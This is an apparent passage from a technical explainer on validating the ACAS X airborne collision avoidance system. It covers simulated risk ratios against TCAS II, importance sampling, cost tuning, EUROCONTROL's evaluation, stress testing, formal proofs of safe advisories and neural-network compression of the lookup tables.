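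For the safety set, the engineers reasoned that when two aircraft pass within half a mile of each other, only chance has kept them from passing closer. The program therefore sets the horizontal miss distance in these encounters below 500 feet and keeps their other features. Whether an NMAC occurs then depends on the vertical separation, which TCAS II and ACAS Xa control. In some generated encounters, the aircraft would have missed each other vertically by a wide margin, so the set can also reveal NMACs that a system causes.

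### The risk ratio and its sampling error

The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. It combines unresolved risk, which comes from NMACs the system failed to prevent, with induced risk, which comes from NMACs it caused.

In the European safety set, the simulations without a collision avoidance system produced 3,835 NMACs, after weighting the encounters to match real traffic. With TCAS II version 7.1, the risk ratio was about 4.9 percent, which corresponds to 188 NMACs. The standard error of a count of rare, independent events is roughly its square root, here about 14, so the standard error of the risk ratio is 14/3,835, or about 0.4 percentage points. This estimate is approximate because the weights make some simulated NMACs count more than others.

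ACAS Xa had a risk ratio of 4.2 percent, or about 161 NMACs, against intruders that do not broadcast their position. If the two systems had flown through separate sets of encounters, the difference of 27 NMACs would have had a standard error of √(188 + 161), or about 19. A difference of 1.4 standard errors is weak evidence that one system is safer.

EUROCONTROL instead ran both systems through the same encounters, which makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose that 150 of the encounters ended in an NMAC with both systems, 38 only with TCAS II and 11 only with ACAS Xa. The 150 shared failures cancel out. The difference is still 27, but its standard error is now √(38 + 11), or 7, so the difference is nearly four standard errors. This split is invented, but EUROCONTROL's actual matched-pair comparison gave more than 99 percent confidence that ACAS Xa was safer overall.

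Even in simulation, NMACs can be too rare to count efficiently. In the US model, about one close encounter in 321 ends in an NMAC without any system, and about one in 5,800 with TCAS II. Most of the computing time would go on encounters that were never dangerous. The remedy is importance sampling, in which the program deliberately generates dangerous encounters more often than they occur and gives each one a smaller weight to compensate:

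Pr(NMAC) ≈ (1/N) Σ wᵢ · Pr(NMAC | encounter i)

Here N is the number of simulated encounters, and the weight wᵢ is the probability of encounter i under the encounter model divided by its probability under the altered sampling.

Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous and that half of these end in an NMAC, so the true probability is 0.0005. A direct sample of 10,000 encounters would contain about five NMACs, with a standard error of 45 percent. If the program makes half of the sample dangerous, each dangerous encounter has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The sample then contains about 2,500 NMACs, and the estimate is 2,500 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.0005. The standard error falls to less than 2 percent.

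Importance sampling helps less when two good systems perform almost equally well. Using an older European model, EUROCONTROL estimated that it would take about 420 million encounters to show a difference between TCAS II and ACAS Xa above 30,000 feet when both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system. It also estimated that sampling only the relevant altitudes would probably cut that number by less than a factor of ten.

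### The 2010 comparison with TCAS II

Kochenderfer and colleagues used importance sampling for the 500,000 encounters in which their first prototype did worse than TCAS II. They sorted the encounters by whether the system alerted and whether an NMAC occurred. The intruder never carried a collision avoidance system. The table gives their results per 100,000 encounters.

| Outcome | Optimized prototype | TCAS II version 7.1 |
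|---|---|---|
| No alert and no NMAC | 86,900 | 48,900 |
| Unnecessary alert, no NMAC | 12,800 | 50,800 |
| Alert that prevented an NMAC | 288 | 293 |
| NMAC without any alert | 6.25 | 0 |
| NMAC despite an alert | 4.50 | 6.08 |
| NMAC caused by an alert | 8.45 | 3.56 |

For the prototype, the last three rows add up to 19.2 NMACs. Without any system there would have been 298.75, so the risk ratio is 6.4 percent. The same calculation gives 3.2 percent for TCAS II.

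These figures leave out altimeter bias. The altimeters in two aircraft can be wrong by different amounts, so aircraft that appear to be 150 feet apart may be less than 100 feet apart. When Kochenderfer and colleagues included this error, the risk ratios rose to 13.6 percent for the prototype and 5.5 percent for TCAS II. The error probably affected the prototype more because the prototype left less vertical separation. TCAS II gave greater separation in 16 percent of encounters and the prototype in 7 percent, with no difference in the rest.

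TCAS II had the lower average risk, but in about 8 of every 100,000 encounters the prototype prevented an NMAC that TCAS II did not. The reverse happened in about 11. In one encounter that only the prototype resolved, both aircraft were flying level until the ownship began to climb after 22 seconds. One second later, the prototype instructed the pilot to descend. TCAS II waited three seconds and then instructed the pilot not to climb. The simulated pilot complied, but an NMAC still occurred.

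In the one encounter that only TCAS II resolved, a climbing intruder levelled off in the path of the descending ownship. The intruder began to level off only one second after the simulated pilot had started the descent that the prototype advised.

The designers tested the prototype in this simulator with only one alert cost, 0.1. A lower cost would have produced more alerts and fewer NMACs, so a fair comparison has to include both the alert rate and the risk ratio.

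### How the developers tuned the costs

Holland and colleagues describe how the ACAS X team chose the costs over nine rounds of tuning. In each round, the team simulated the current table and compared it with TCAS II on safety, disruption to air traffic and acceptability to pilots. Experts listed the behaviours they wanted to change in order of importance. The tuning team then worked out which costs were responsible, changed them or added new ones, and recomputed the table.

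The team replayed more than 100,000 real encounters, recorded around 21 busy groups of US airports, to see how often the system would interrupt normal flights. They also examined hundreds of encounters individually and tried versions of the logic in a flight simulator. They plotted the advisory at each altitude and time, which helped them find the cause of poor results.

The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS II overall, but more instructions to climb or descend, which are the alerts that most disturb pilots and controllers. The team raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Later versions replaced many of the climbs and descents with instructions to level off or limit vertical speed.

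The first version also issued 54 percent more advisories to cross the intruder's altitude than TCAS II did. Pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them, even when crossing is the safest choice. After tuning, ACAS X issued 53 percent fewer crossing advisories than TCAS II.

The experts accepted a reversal only if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first advisory and created an unsafe vertical chase, in which both aircraft climb or descend together. They took any other reversal as a sign that the first advisory had been wrong. Raising the penalties for reversals eventually cut their number to about a third of the TCAS II figure.

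By its ninth version, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48 percent in the US encounter model, compared with 3.60 percent for TCAS II. The number of alerts had fallen by 59 percent according to the paper's summary of results, or 50 percent according to its text. Advisories that later had to be strengthened were still 6 percent more common than with TCAS II, despite the team's rule that ACAS X should match or beat TCAS II on every measure. The team explained that ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory expected to be safe, whereas TCAS II often starts with a strong one and weakens it later.

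The developers therefore revised the policy many times before it flew in an aircraft. This version went to flight tests in August 2013, and they kept changing the policy after the industry standard came out in 2018. The version that EUROCONTROL tested included a later set of changes to the threat logic.

The team measured the final improvement from tuning with the same US model and recorded encounters that had guided its changes. Repeated adjustment can fit a policy to the peculiarities of its test data. This is less of a danger here than for a large neural network, because the data sets are large and there are few costs to adjust, but a test on different traffic is more informative.

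### The European validation

Between 2020 and 2022, EUROCONTROL compared ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1 in simulated encounters across four altitude bands: below 5,000 feet, from 5,000 to 13,500 feet, from 13,500 to 28,500 feet, and above 28,500 feet. The safety set contained nine million encounters. Running them with different combinations of equipment and pilot behaviour took about 140 million simulations and three months of cloud computing.

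The simulations distinguished intruders that broadcast their satellite-derived position from those that do not, because broadcasts let ACAS Xa track an intruder more accurately.

| Measure | TCAS II version 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all encounters, pilots follow advisories | 4.9% | 3.7% with broadcasts, 4.2% without |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped, one pilot does not follow | 3.9% | 2.1% |
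| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped, 5,000–13,500 feet | 0.36% | 0.40% with broadcasts, 0.46% without |
| Resolution advisories in the radar set | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close radar encounters without a corrective advisory, out of 86 | 2 | 13 |
| Vertical deviations above 300 feet, intruder unequipped, radar set | 71 | 99 |
| Little or no warning before a resolution advisory, intruder unequipped, radar set | 71 | 104 |

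Overall, ACAS Xa reduced the risk of an NMAC by 16 to 24 percent compared with TCAS II. Holland and colleagues had reported a 59 percent reduction in the US model. The two figures cover different traffic and different versions of ACAS X, so the gap does not by itself show that tuning exaggerated the benefit.

The improvement was larger, about 47 percent, when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system and one pilot did not follow the advisory. This matters because a pilot in a recorded encounter between two equipped aircraft may well respond late or not at all. When both pilots followed their advisories, TCAS II was so effective that the overall difference between the systems was not statistically significant.

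ACAS Xa also issued about 60 percent fewer resolution advisories in the radar set. Much of the reduction came in encounters where an aircraft climbs or descends and levels off 1,000 feet from another. Such encounters are the main source of unwanted advisories in Europe, because a straight-line projection of the climb can pass through the other aircraft's altitude even though the pilot intends to level off before reaching it. When only one aircraft was levelling off, ACAS Xa cut advisories by 86 percent in the radar set and by about 40 percent in CREME ATM.

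### Where ACAS Xa did worse

The most serious weakness appeared between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. When both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system and both pilots followed its advisories, ACAS Xa had a higher risk ratio than TCAS II, with more than 99 percent confidence. EUROCONTROL traced the difference to vertical chases in which ACAS Xa issued an advisory to level off on the other side of the intruder's altitude. This crossing level-off could greatly reduce the separation and cause an NMAC.

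When the engineers added the largest sensor errors that the standard allows, the problem also appeared in the combined results for equipped and unequipped intruders in this band. Against intruders that did not broadcast their position, risk was 39 percent higher with ACAS Xa than with TCAS II, though with only 94 percent confidence. In most of the failures with an unequipped intruder, the intruder was climbing or descending at more than 5,000 feet per minute.

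EUROCONTROL still considered ACAS Xa acceptable. It argued that the extra risk between two equipped aircraft was at most about 0.1 percentage points, while the benefit when one pilot does not follow an advisory was 1.8 percentage points. The benefit would outweigh the extra risk if more than about one pilot in 18 did not follow an advisory, and operational studies suggested that the real proportion was higher. The argument is plausible, but it compares a benefit averaged over all altitudes with an extra risk specific to one altitude band.

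ACAS Xa also issued corrective advisories in a smaller share of very close encounters, 85 percent compared with 97 percent for TCAS II and a European target of 95 percent. EUROCONTROL defined these encounters as within half a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically at lower altitudes, with wider limits for cruising aircraft. The encounters without a corrective advisory all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no substantial increase in collision risk. The industry's working groups accepted the lack of advisories in these cases in exchange for fewer alerts, and EUROCONTROL recommended training pilots to expect it.

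Some operational changes were also unfavourable. Against unequipped intruders, ACAS Xa issued about twice as many reversals as TCAS II in the radar set and 36 percent more in CREME ATM. It also issued six advisories, compared with one for TCAS II, to aircraft approaching their assigned altitude at less than 1,500 feet per minute. Pilots use this slower approach specifically to avoid unnecessary alerts, although six cases in 12 million flight hours is very few.

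EUROCONTROL's findings are unclear on how often ACAS Xa tells a level aircraft to climb or descend when another aircraft levels off 1,000 feet above or below it. These advisories are especially unwelcome. The discussion of CREME ATM reports more of them with ACAS Xa, while the summary table reports about a third fewer.

### Searching for likely failures

Random sampling produces dangerous encounters only as often as the sampling method generates them, so engineers can also build sets made up entirely of difficult cases. After the Überlingen collision, EUROCONTROL developed a model that generates only vertical chases with very little vertical separation, in which one aircraft does not cooperate. In an updated version, ACAS Xa reduced the risk by about 70 percent compared with TCAS II version 7.1. But such a set tests only a kind of failure that engineers already know about.

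Adaptive stress testing is a computer search for failures that nobody has specified in advance. Ritchie Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied it to an ACAS X prototype in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). In an ordinary simulation, the disturbances at each step, such as changes in how the aircraft manoeuvre, are random. Adaptive stress testing uses a search program to choose them instead, to find the most likely sequence that ends in an NMAC.

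The method treats this search as a Markov decision process in which the actions are disturbances to the aircraft, not advisories. At each step, the program receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. It also receives a bonus if an NMAC occurs, or a penalty that grows with the miss distance if the encounter ends safely. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the highest total reward is the most likely path to an NMAC.

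For example, one path might need a single disturbance with a probability of 0.001, while another needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.2 each. The logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first path and −4.8 for the second, so the program ranks the second path higher, which has a probability of 0.008. It finds such paths by reinforcement learning, trying many sequences of disturbances and spending more time on those that have given high rewards. It does not need access to the collision avoidance system's internal state.

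The search found NMACs with one intruder and with several, and did so more efficiently than direct random sampling. In some of these failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the advisory but before the pilot responded. By the time the pilot obeyed, the advised direction led back towards the other aircraft.

Lee and colleagues later extended the method to compare ACAS X with TCAS II. The program ran both systems at once and searched for encounters in which the ACAS X prototype failed but TCAS II succeeded. It found some, which gave the developers specific cases to investigate. This search cannot show which system is safer overall, because it ignores encounters in which ACAS X does better.

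A search that finds no failure also does not prove that none exists. Bak and Tran later examined this limitation for the prototype neural networks by comparing random simulation with exhaustive analysis.

### Assumptions shared by the design and the tests

Simulation can expose a mistake in the planning model only if the test model does not contain the same mistake. The 2010 comparison met this condition for horizontal motion, which the test encounters included and the planning model lacked.

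The planning models and the standard tests were less independent in their treatment of pilots, since both assumed that pilots respond about five seconds after a first advisory. If real pilots take longer, both the optimization and the main safety results will be too favourable. EUROCONTROL partly addressed this by simulating encounters in which one pilot did not respond at all, but it did not vary the strength and timing of the response for different kinds of advisory.

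Encounter models can also omit or distort dangerous behaviour. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that its previous model had not adequately represented encounters like the one at Überlingen. Results from the new model, CREME ATM, also differed from the radar recordings on some points. Against unequipped intruders, ACAS Xa issued five times as many crossing level-offs as TCAS II in the radar set, but about a quarter fewer in CREME ATM. These advisories account for the extra risk between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. The radar counts were small, but EUROCONTROL generally trusted them more where the two sources differed, because there was more opportunity for distortion in the modelled encounters.

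The European simulations did not model wind or future traffic. They also included only two aircraft at a time, because the recordings contained too few encounters among three or more aircraft to fit a reliable model. For those larger encounters, EUROCONTROL relied on US simulations, in which ACAS Xa had performed better than TCAS II.

A simulated risk ratio does not predict how many collisions a system will prevent in service. EUROCONTROL estimated that Europe would have a mid-air collision about every three years without TCAS II and about every ten years with it. That leaves roughly 30 percent of the original risk, compared with 4.9 percent in the simulations. The simulated figure applies only when pilots always follow their advisories and the equipment is working. EUROCONTROL concluded that, until pilots follow advisories accurately, improving their responses will bring more benefit than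 improving the logic.

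## Proofs and exhaustive checks on the tables

Simulation, however extensive, only samples the encounters that could happen. Some researchers have instead checked every case in a mathematical model of ACAS X. Their results have no sampling error, but a model must be simple to be analysed completely, so it leaves out much that a simulator includes.

### Calculating the probability of an event

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely an event is from every state of a model with random transitions. The calculation resembles dynamic programming, except that the table already fixes the advisory in each state. The probability of an NMAC from a state is the average of the probabilities from its possible next states, weighted by how likely each next state is.

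Von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied this method at NASA's Ames Research Center in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014). They did not have access to the table then under development, so they rebuilt the 2011 prototype from its published description. Their model has the same five variables and random accelerations as the prototype. They wrote each question as a formula in PCTL, a logic for statements about probability and time, and calculated the answer for every state.

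From the worst starting state, 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was 0.07 percent. With a pilot who always responds immediately, the highest probability fell to about 2 in 100 million. In this model, nearly all NMACs therefore happen because the pilot responds late or not at all.

The program can also print the most likely path to an event. In one path to an NMAC with a prompt pilot, the ownship starts 1,000 feet below the intruder and climbs fast enough to pass well above it, so the system issues no advisory. With 22 seconds left, the intruder begins to climb too. Seven seconds later, the system advises a descent and then strengthens it, but the intruder's climb slows at that moment. The aircraft end up only 100 feet apart. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found it encouraging that the most likely failure needed such an intricate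 sequence.

A search also found states in which the system gives no advisory although the chance of an NMAC exceeds 10 percent. This is certain to happen when both aircraft are level, within 100 feet of the same altitude and less than about 12 seconds from the loss of horizontal separation. But the probability of reaching such a state was at most 0.3 percent from any starting state.

Another unwanted behaviour is the split advisory, in which the system alerts, stops and then alerts again. In one example, it advised a climb for two seconds, withdrew the advice when the intruder stopped descending, and advised a descent one second later. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggested that the costs might encourage this. A direct reversal from climb to descent costs 0.01. Pausing for a second and then issuing a new alert costs 0.01 minus a reward of 0.0001, or 0.0099, so splitting a reversal into two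 alerts can slightly lower the total cost.

### The effect of the grid

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou evaluated the same table on finer and finer grids. The estimated probability of an NMAC fell from 4.9 per 10,000 encounters with 50-foot altitude steps to 2.9 with 10-foot steps. Simulation without a grid gave about 2.5. The coarse grid therefore overstated the table's risk. This was probably in part because the model counted a final separation of exactly 100 feet as an NMAC, and interpolation spread some of that penalty to larger separations.

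New tables computed on a finer grid with the same costs alerted less often and allowed more NMACs than the original. Their total score was still better, because the optimization used the more precise information to avoid alerts. The balance between safety and disruption therefore depends on the grid as well as on the 0.01 penalty for an alert, and the designers have to retune the costs whenever they change the grid.

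The two researchers wrote a search program that systematically tries different costs until it finds a table that meets chosen targets or proves that none exists. With the costs retuned, a finer altitude grid reduced the simulated probability of an NMAC from about 2.6 to 2.1 per 10,000 encounters. The benefit stopped at altitude steps of about 33 feet. Finer steps in vertical speed alone made almost no difference, so the researchers recommended using any spare memory for a finer altitude grid first.

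PRISM, a standard model checker, could not analyse even a simplified version of the original model, which has 4.8 million states, so the researchers wrote their own program. It kept only one time step in memory and could handle more than a billion states. In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) also calculated event probabilities, and the most likely paths to those events, for every state of a model of aircraft flight and ACAS X.

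Von Essen and Giannakopoulou took their assumptions about aircraft and pilots from the design of the prototype, so their analysis could not reveal a mistake in those assumptions. The analysis also has to be repeated for every new table.

### A safe region for one advisory

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out, without using the design model's probabilities, where the intruder must be for each advisory to be certain to prevent an NMAC. They call this set of positions and speeds the safe region. The team came from Carnegie Mellon University, where André Platzer had developed the logic used in the verification, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

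Both aircraft are assumed to fly straight when seen from above, at constant horizontal speeds, and the intruder is assumed to keep a constant vertical speed too. The ownship has exact values for all positions and speeds. When instructed to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, its pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g or more until reaching that speed, and then climbs at least that fast.

The slowest climb that complies has two parts. Let v be the ownship's vertical speed at the start, u the target speed, and a the minimum acceleration, with all vertical motion measured relative to the intruder. The height gained after t seconds is:

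v·t + a·t²/2, until the ownship reaches the target speed

u·t − (u − v)²/(2a), from then on

Every pilot who complies will be at or above this lowest path. The intruder is therefore safe if, at every moment, it is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the path.

Suppose two aircraft in level flight are 8,500 feet apart, head-on, and closing at 800 feet per second. The intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally after ten seconds. The advisory requires a climb of at least 25 feet per second, which the ownship reaches after about three seconds. Allowing for the 39 feet lost while it accelerates, the ownship has gained at least 25 × 10 − 39 = 211 feet after ten seconds, and it is still climbing. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder starts less than 111 feet above the ownship, since the ownship will then be more than 100 feet above it. No higher starting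 position is in the safe region, because the pilot may climb faster than the advisory requires.

If the pilot takes three seconds to respond and might accelerate downwards at a third of g in the meantime, the ownship could still be 76 feet below its original altitude after ten seconds. The same advisory is then provably safe only if the intruder starts more than 176 feet below the ownship. Pilots would rarely push the aircraft down just before a climb, but a worst-case condition has to cover this motion if the model allows it.

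Encounters at other angles reduce to the head-on case. If the intruder's path relative to the ownship passes 300 feet to one side, the team replaces the 500-foot radius with √(500² − 300²), or 400 feet, and uses the same equations. If the path passes more than 500 feet to one side, an NMAC is impossible.

### A proof that covers continuous time

A computer cannot check every moment of a flight one by one, since there are infinitely many. The team therefore proved the safe regions correct in differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The theorem has the form:

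p → [α] q

This means that if condition p holds at the start, condition q holds after every possible run of the program α. Among other things, p requires that the intruder is in the safe region for the current advisory. q is the condition that the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically.

The program α is a loop. The system either keeps its advisory or issues a new one whose safe region contains the intruder. The pilot then chooses any vertical acceleration that complies. The aircraft move according to three differential equations:

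r′ = −rᵥ,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a

Here r is the horizontal distance, rᵥ the closing speed, h the intruder's height relative to the ownship, v the relative vertical speed, and a the pilot's chosen acceleration. The motion can continue for any length of time before the loop repeats, and the loop can repeat any number of times. Because the motion can stop at any instant and q must hold whenever it stops, the theorem also rules out an NMAC between the system's once-a-second updates.

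The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true each time the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that the intruder is in the safe region. Suppose a pilot has complied for four seconds. The ownship is then at least as high as the lowest complying path, and its vertical speed is at least as great. A new lowest path drawn from this position cannot drop below the rest of the old one, so an intruder that was safely below the old path is also safely below the new one. The same argument holds after 4.01 seconds or any other time.

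The team checked the proof with KeYmaera, a program that verifies each logical step. They also proved that the condition about all future times is equivalent to a short list of inequalities in the present positions and speeds. A computer can evaluate these inequalities quickly for each state without simulating anything, which made it practical to test the table.

### Comparing the regions with the table

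Jeannin and colleagues compared the safe regions with run 13, a development version of the ACAS Xa table. The table stored costs for 648,591,384,375 states, each a combination of altitude difference, vertical speeds, horizontal position and motion, and previous advisory. For each state, a program looked up the table's advisory and checked whether the intruder was in that advisory's safe region. A state counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed this test but another available advisory passed. If no available advisory passed, the state counted as unresolvable.

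With a three-second pilot delay, 2.3 percent of the states were counterexamples, compared with 2.4 percent with no delay. The team put the remaining states in a single category that included both safe states and unresolvable ones.

These percentages are shares of the points in a table, so they do not measure how often ACAS X fails in flight. The designers placed the points more densely where encounters are likely to be dangerous. They also included points for aircraft climbing or descending at 10,000 feet per minute, which is rare in airline traffic.

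In one counterexample, the aircraft are head-on, 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet above the ownship and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the ownship is climbing at the same rate. If both hold these rates, the ownship passes about 1,000 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is not to climb. If the pilot levels off immediately and no further advisory follows, the aircraft are 67 feet apart vertically when they meet.

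The researchers traced this counterexample mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would lose horizontal separation, and the developers began improving those estimates. The developers had found a similar case through simulation and were already correcting it.

Other counterexamples are less troubling. In one, a descending intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet above. The table gives no advisory for one second, during which the ownship might climb. One second later, an instruction to descend leaves 99.84 feet of vertical separation, about two inches below the limit.

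### Advisories that can still be corrected

The developers objected that the test was too strict. ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory that may be unsafe if the pilot follows it forever, but the system can strengthen it later. The team turned counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, which resolved many of them with later advisories.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore defined a weaker condition in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. An advisory is "safeable" if it is already safe or if later advisories can make it safe. To test a climb advisory, they calculate the lowest and highest positions the ownship could reach before the pilot starts to follow a second advisory. They then check whether the ownship could avoid the intruder with the strongest available climb from the lowest position or the strongest available descent from the highest.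 The first advisory passes if either would work and no NMAC can occur in the meantime.

This test needs an upper limit on how hard the pilot climbs as well as a lower one. Otherwise the ownship could be arbitrarily high when the system tries to reverse the climb.

The team ran both tests with 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. The ranges in this table cover all 16 combinations.

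| Test | States checked | Table's advisory fails but another passes | No advisory passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe if followed forever | About 196 billion | 14.8–15.5 billion | 10.4–13.5 billion |
| Safe if later corrected | 648 billion | 32–899 million | 11.0–14.2 billion |

The stricter test covered only states with no previous advisory in force, so its counts are not directly comparable with the 2015 percentages. Under the weaker test, counterexamples made up at most 0.14 percent of the table. The number of counterexamples depended heavily on how freely the pilot could manoeuvre. With a five-second delay before the first response and a seven-second delay before the second, there were 32 million when the pilot flew almost exactly as expected and 899 million when the model allowed large accelerations.

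In one of the remaining counterexamples, the intruder is 300 feet above the ownship, 1,500 feet away horizontally and closing at only 90 feet per second. The intruder is descending at 3,000 feet per minute and the ownship at 2,000. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The fastest descent the system can later advise is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder keeps gaining on the ownship, and the pilot cannot respond to a reversal in time. An initial instruction not to descend, followed by a climb, would have prevented the NMAC.

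Even this weaker test can flag states that are not dangerous, because it requires one follow-up advisory to work for every position the ownship might reach, whereas the real system can see what the pilot does before choosing. The proofs guarantee only that a state that passes is safe under the assumptions. Jeannin and colleagues gave the developers a set of short encounters, based on the counterexamples, for testing and tuning the full system.

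### Gaps between the grid points

The comparison covered every stored point, but not the averaged costs that the software uses between points. An advisory can have the lowest cost between two points without having the lowest cost at either of them. Suppose that climbing costs 0 at one point and 1 at the next, descending costs 1 and 0, and levelling off costs 0.4 at both. Halfway between them, climbing and descending each cost 0.5, so the system advises levelling off, which a check of the two points would not have tested.

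Jeannin and colleagues therefore described their comparison as a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. They proposed extending it to whole cells of the grid. If every corner of a cell has the same best advisory, that advisory is also best everywhere inside the cell. Cells whose corners have different best advisories would need closer analysis.

The comparison also left out the costs that the software adds in flight, including those for coordinating with another equipped aircraft. Adding them would have made an already large calculation several orders of magnitude larger.

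### Intruders that manoeuvre

Assuming that the intruder never changes its speed or direction is a serious restriction, since many dangerous encounters happen because an aircraft turns or levels off unexpectedly. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) removes part of this restriction by treating the encounter as a game. The ownship chooses its acceleration first. The intruder can then change its own acceleration, up to a limit c, any number of times before the ownship can react.

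The ownship provably has a winning strategy, meaning that it can choose its acceleration to prevent an NMAC whatever the intruder does within its limits. If the original proof required an acceleration of a, the ownship now accelerates at a + c until it reaches the target vertical speed relative to the intruder. It then accelerates at c, in case the intruder is doing the same. The relative motion is then at least as favourable as in the original proof, so the same safe region applies.

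This theorem requires more of the pilot than the earlier one, which covered everyone who complied with the advisory. If the intruder can accelerate at a quarter of g, the ownship may need to accelerate at half of g, twice what the standard model assumes for a first advisory, so a pilot who complied in the usual way might not be protected.

In a separate model, the intruder can vary the horizontal closing speed up to a maximum but cannot turn back to chase the ownship. Cleaveland and colleagues also extended the theorem about correctable advisories to cover intruders that manoeuvre vertically. All these proofs concern conditions on positions and speeds, so engineers can reuse them for new tables. Researchers later applied safe regions of this kind to neural networks.

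### Average cost and worst cases

A policy that minimizes average cost can violate a worst-case condition even if its model is perfect. Suppose that staying silent carries a 0.5 percent chance of an NMAC and that an alert would remove it. The prototype's costs justify an alert only if it lowers the chance of an NMAC by at least one percentage point, so the optimal policy is to stay silent. A worst-case test rejects that choice because an NMAC is possible, regardless of how likely it is.

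A counterexample is not necessarily a defect. An aircraft climbing very fast is likely to level off soon, so an advisory that looks wrong on a straight-line projection may be the better choice. The table accounts for such probabilities, whereas the safe regions are defined for an intruder that continues in a straight line. No design could satisfy the condition everywhere, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to separate them.

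The "do not climb" example was a defect because the table's estimate of when the aircraft would meet was wrong. That made its expected costs wrong, so the advisory could not be defended as a sensible risk. Split advisories are different because the optimization may have minimized the stated costs correctly, but the designers had not meant to give two alerts a lower cost than one reversal.

The two descending aircraft are a harder case. The table would have issued an alert either way, so avoiding alerts does not explain the advisory, although telling a descending pilot to stop descending is more disruptive than telling them to continue. The worst-case test does not estimate how likely the intruder was to keep descending at the same rate, which is needed to judge whether the advisory was reasonable.

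In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X. The designers could add a prohibitive penalty for unsafe advisories when computing the table. They could add a similar penalty in flight, through the mechanism that already handles coordination and height above the ground. Or a separate component could check each advisory before the pilot hears it and substitute a safe one if necessary. The separate check would give the strongest guarantee, as long as the aircraft behaved as the proof assumes, but it would add a component to the system. With any of these methods, the designers would have to decide how many extra alerts to accept to avoid unlikely collisions.

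## Compressing the tables into neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, has a separate table for turn advisories that was too big for the certified computers many aircraft carry. To shrink it, researchers at Stanford University, Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory tried storing repeated parts of the table only once. They also tried training neural networks to approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space.

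### Why turn advisories need more memory

A table for turns has to describe horizontal motion in full, whereas the airliner table can reduce the horizontal situation to a single time. The turn table instead reduces the vertical situation to the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has seven variables: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the ownship, the two speeds, the time to loss of vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and left or right turns at 1.5 (weak) or 3 (strong) degrees per second.

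Dynamic programming over these variables produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. The developers removed grid points in regions where the values change smoothly, which made the table 180 times smaller. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) starts from this smaller table, which has 120 million states with five values each. At four bytes per number, these 600 million numbers occupy 2.4 gigabytes.

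Ordinary computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen wanted a version that would run on older equipment (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2018). There was no formal limit, but they thought less than 120 megabytes would be small enough. Storing each number in two bytes, which had worked for an early ACAS Xa table, would still have left 1.2 gigabytes. Later figures are higher. Pagetti (2023), a researcher at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, put the ACAS Xu tables at 4 gigabytes.

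### Folding the table

The first method, which the 2016 team named origami compression, looks for parts of the table that are nearly the same. The program splits the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and new advisories. For each combination of the five geometric variables, it finds the lowest value across all times to loss of vertical separation, stores that value separately, and subtracts it from the others.

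Suppose one small table contains the values 7, 5 and 4 at three successive times, and another contains 12, 10 and 9. Subtracting each table's minimum leaves 3, 1 and 0 in both cases. The program can store this pattern once, along with the two minimums, 4 and 9. In flight, the software adds the right minimum back.

Tables rarely match exactly, so the program measures how much two tables differ. It divides the standard deviation of the differences between their entries by the average range of their values. If the result is below a chosen tolerance, the two tables share one copy. The program also compares each table with mirror images of the others, since the response to an intruder on the left should mirror the response to one on the right.

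With a very small tolerance, 15 distinct tables remained and the whole set took up 813 megabytes. With the largest tolerance, all 25 tables merged into one, but the set still took up 173 megabytes, largely because of the stored minimums. Folding therefore never reached the 120-megabyte target, even at a tolerance that changed the preferred advisory in almost 12 percent of states. Looking up a value also took about 30 percent longer.

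### Fitting a network to the table

The second method replaces the stored values with a formula that computes them. In a ReLU network, each layer calculates

output = max(0, W · input + b)

Each layer before the last multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, W, adds a list of constants, b, and replaces any negative result with zero. The final layer leaves negative results unchanged and gives one number for each advisory. Training adjusts the weights and constants until these numbers are close to those in the table.

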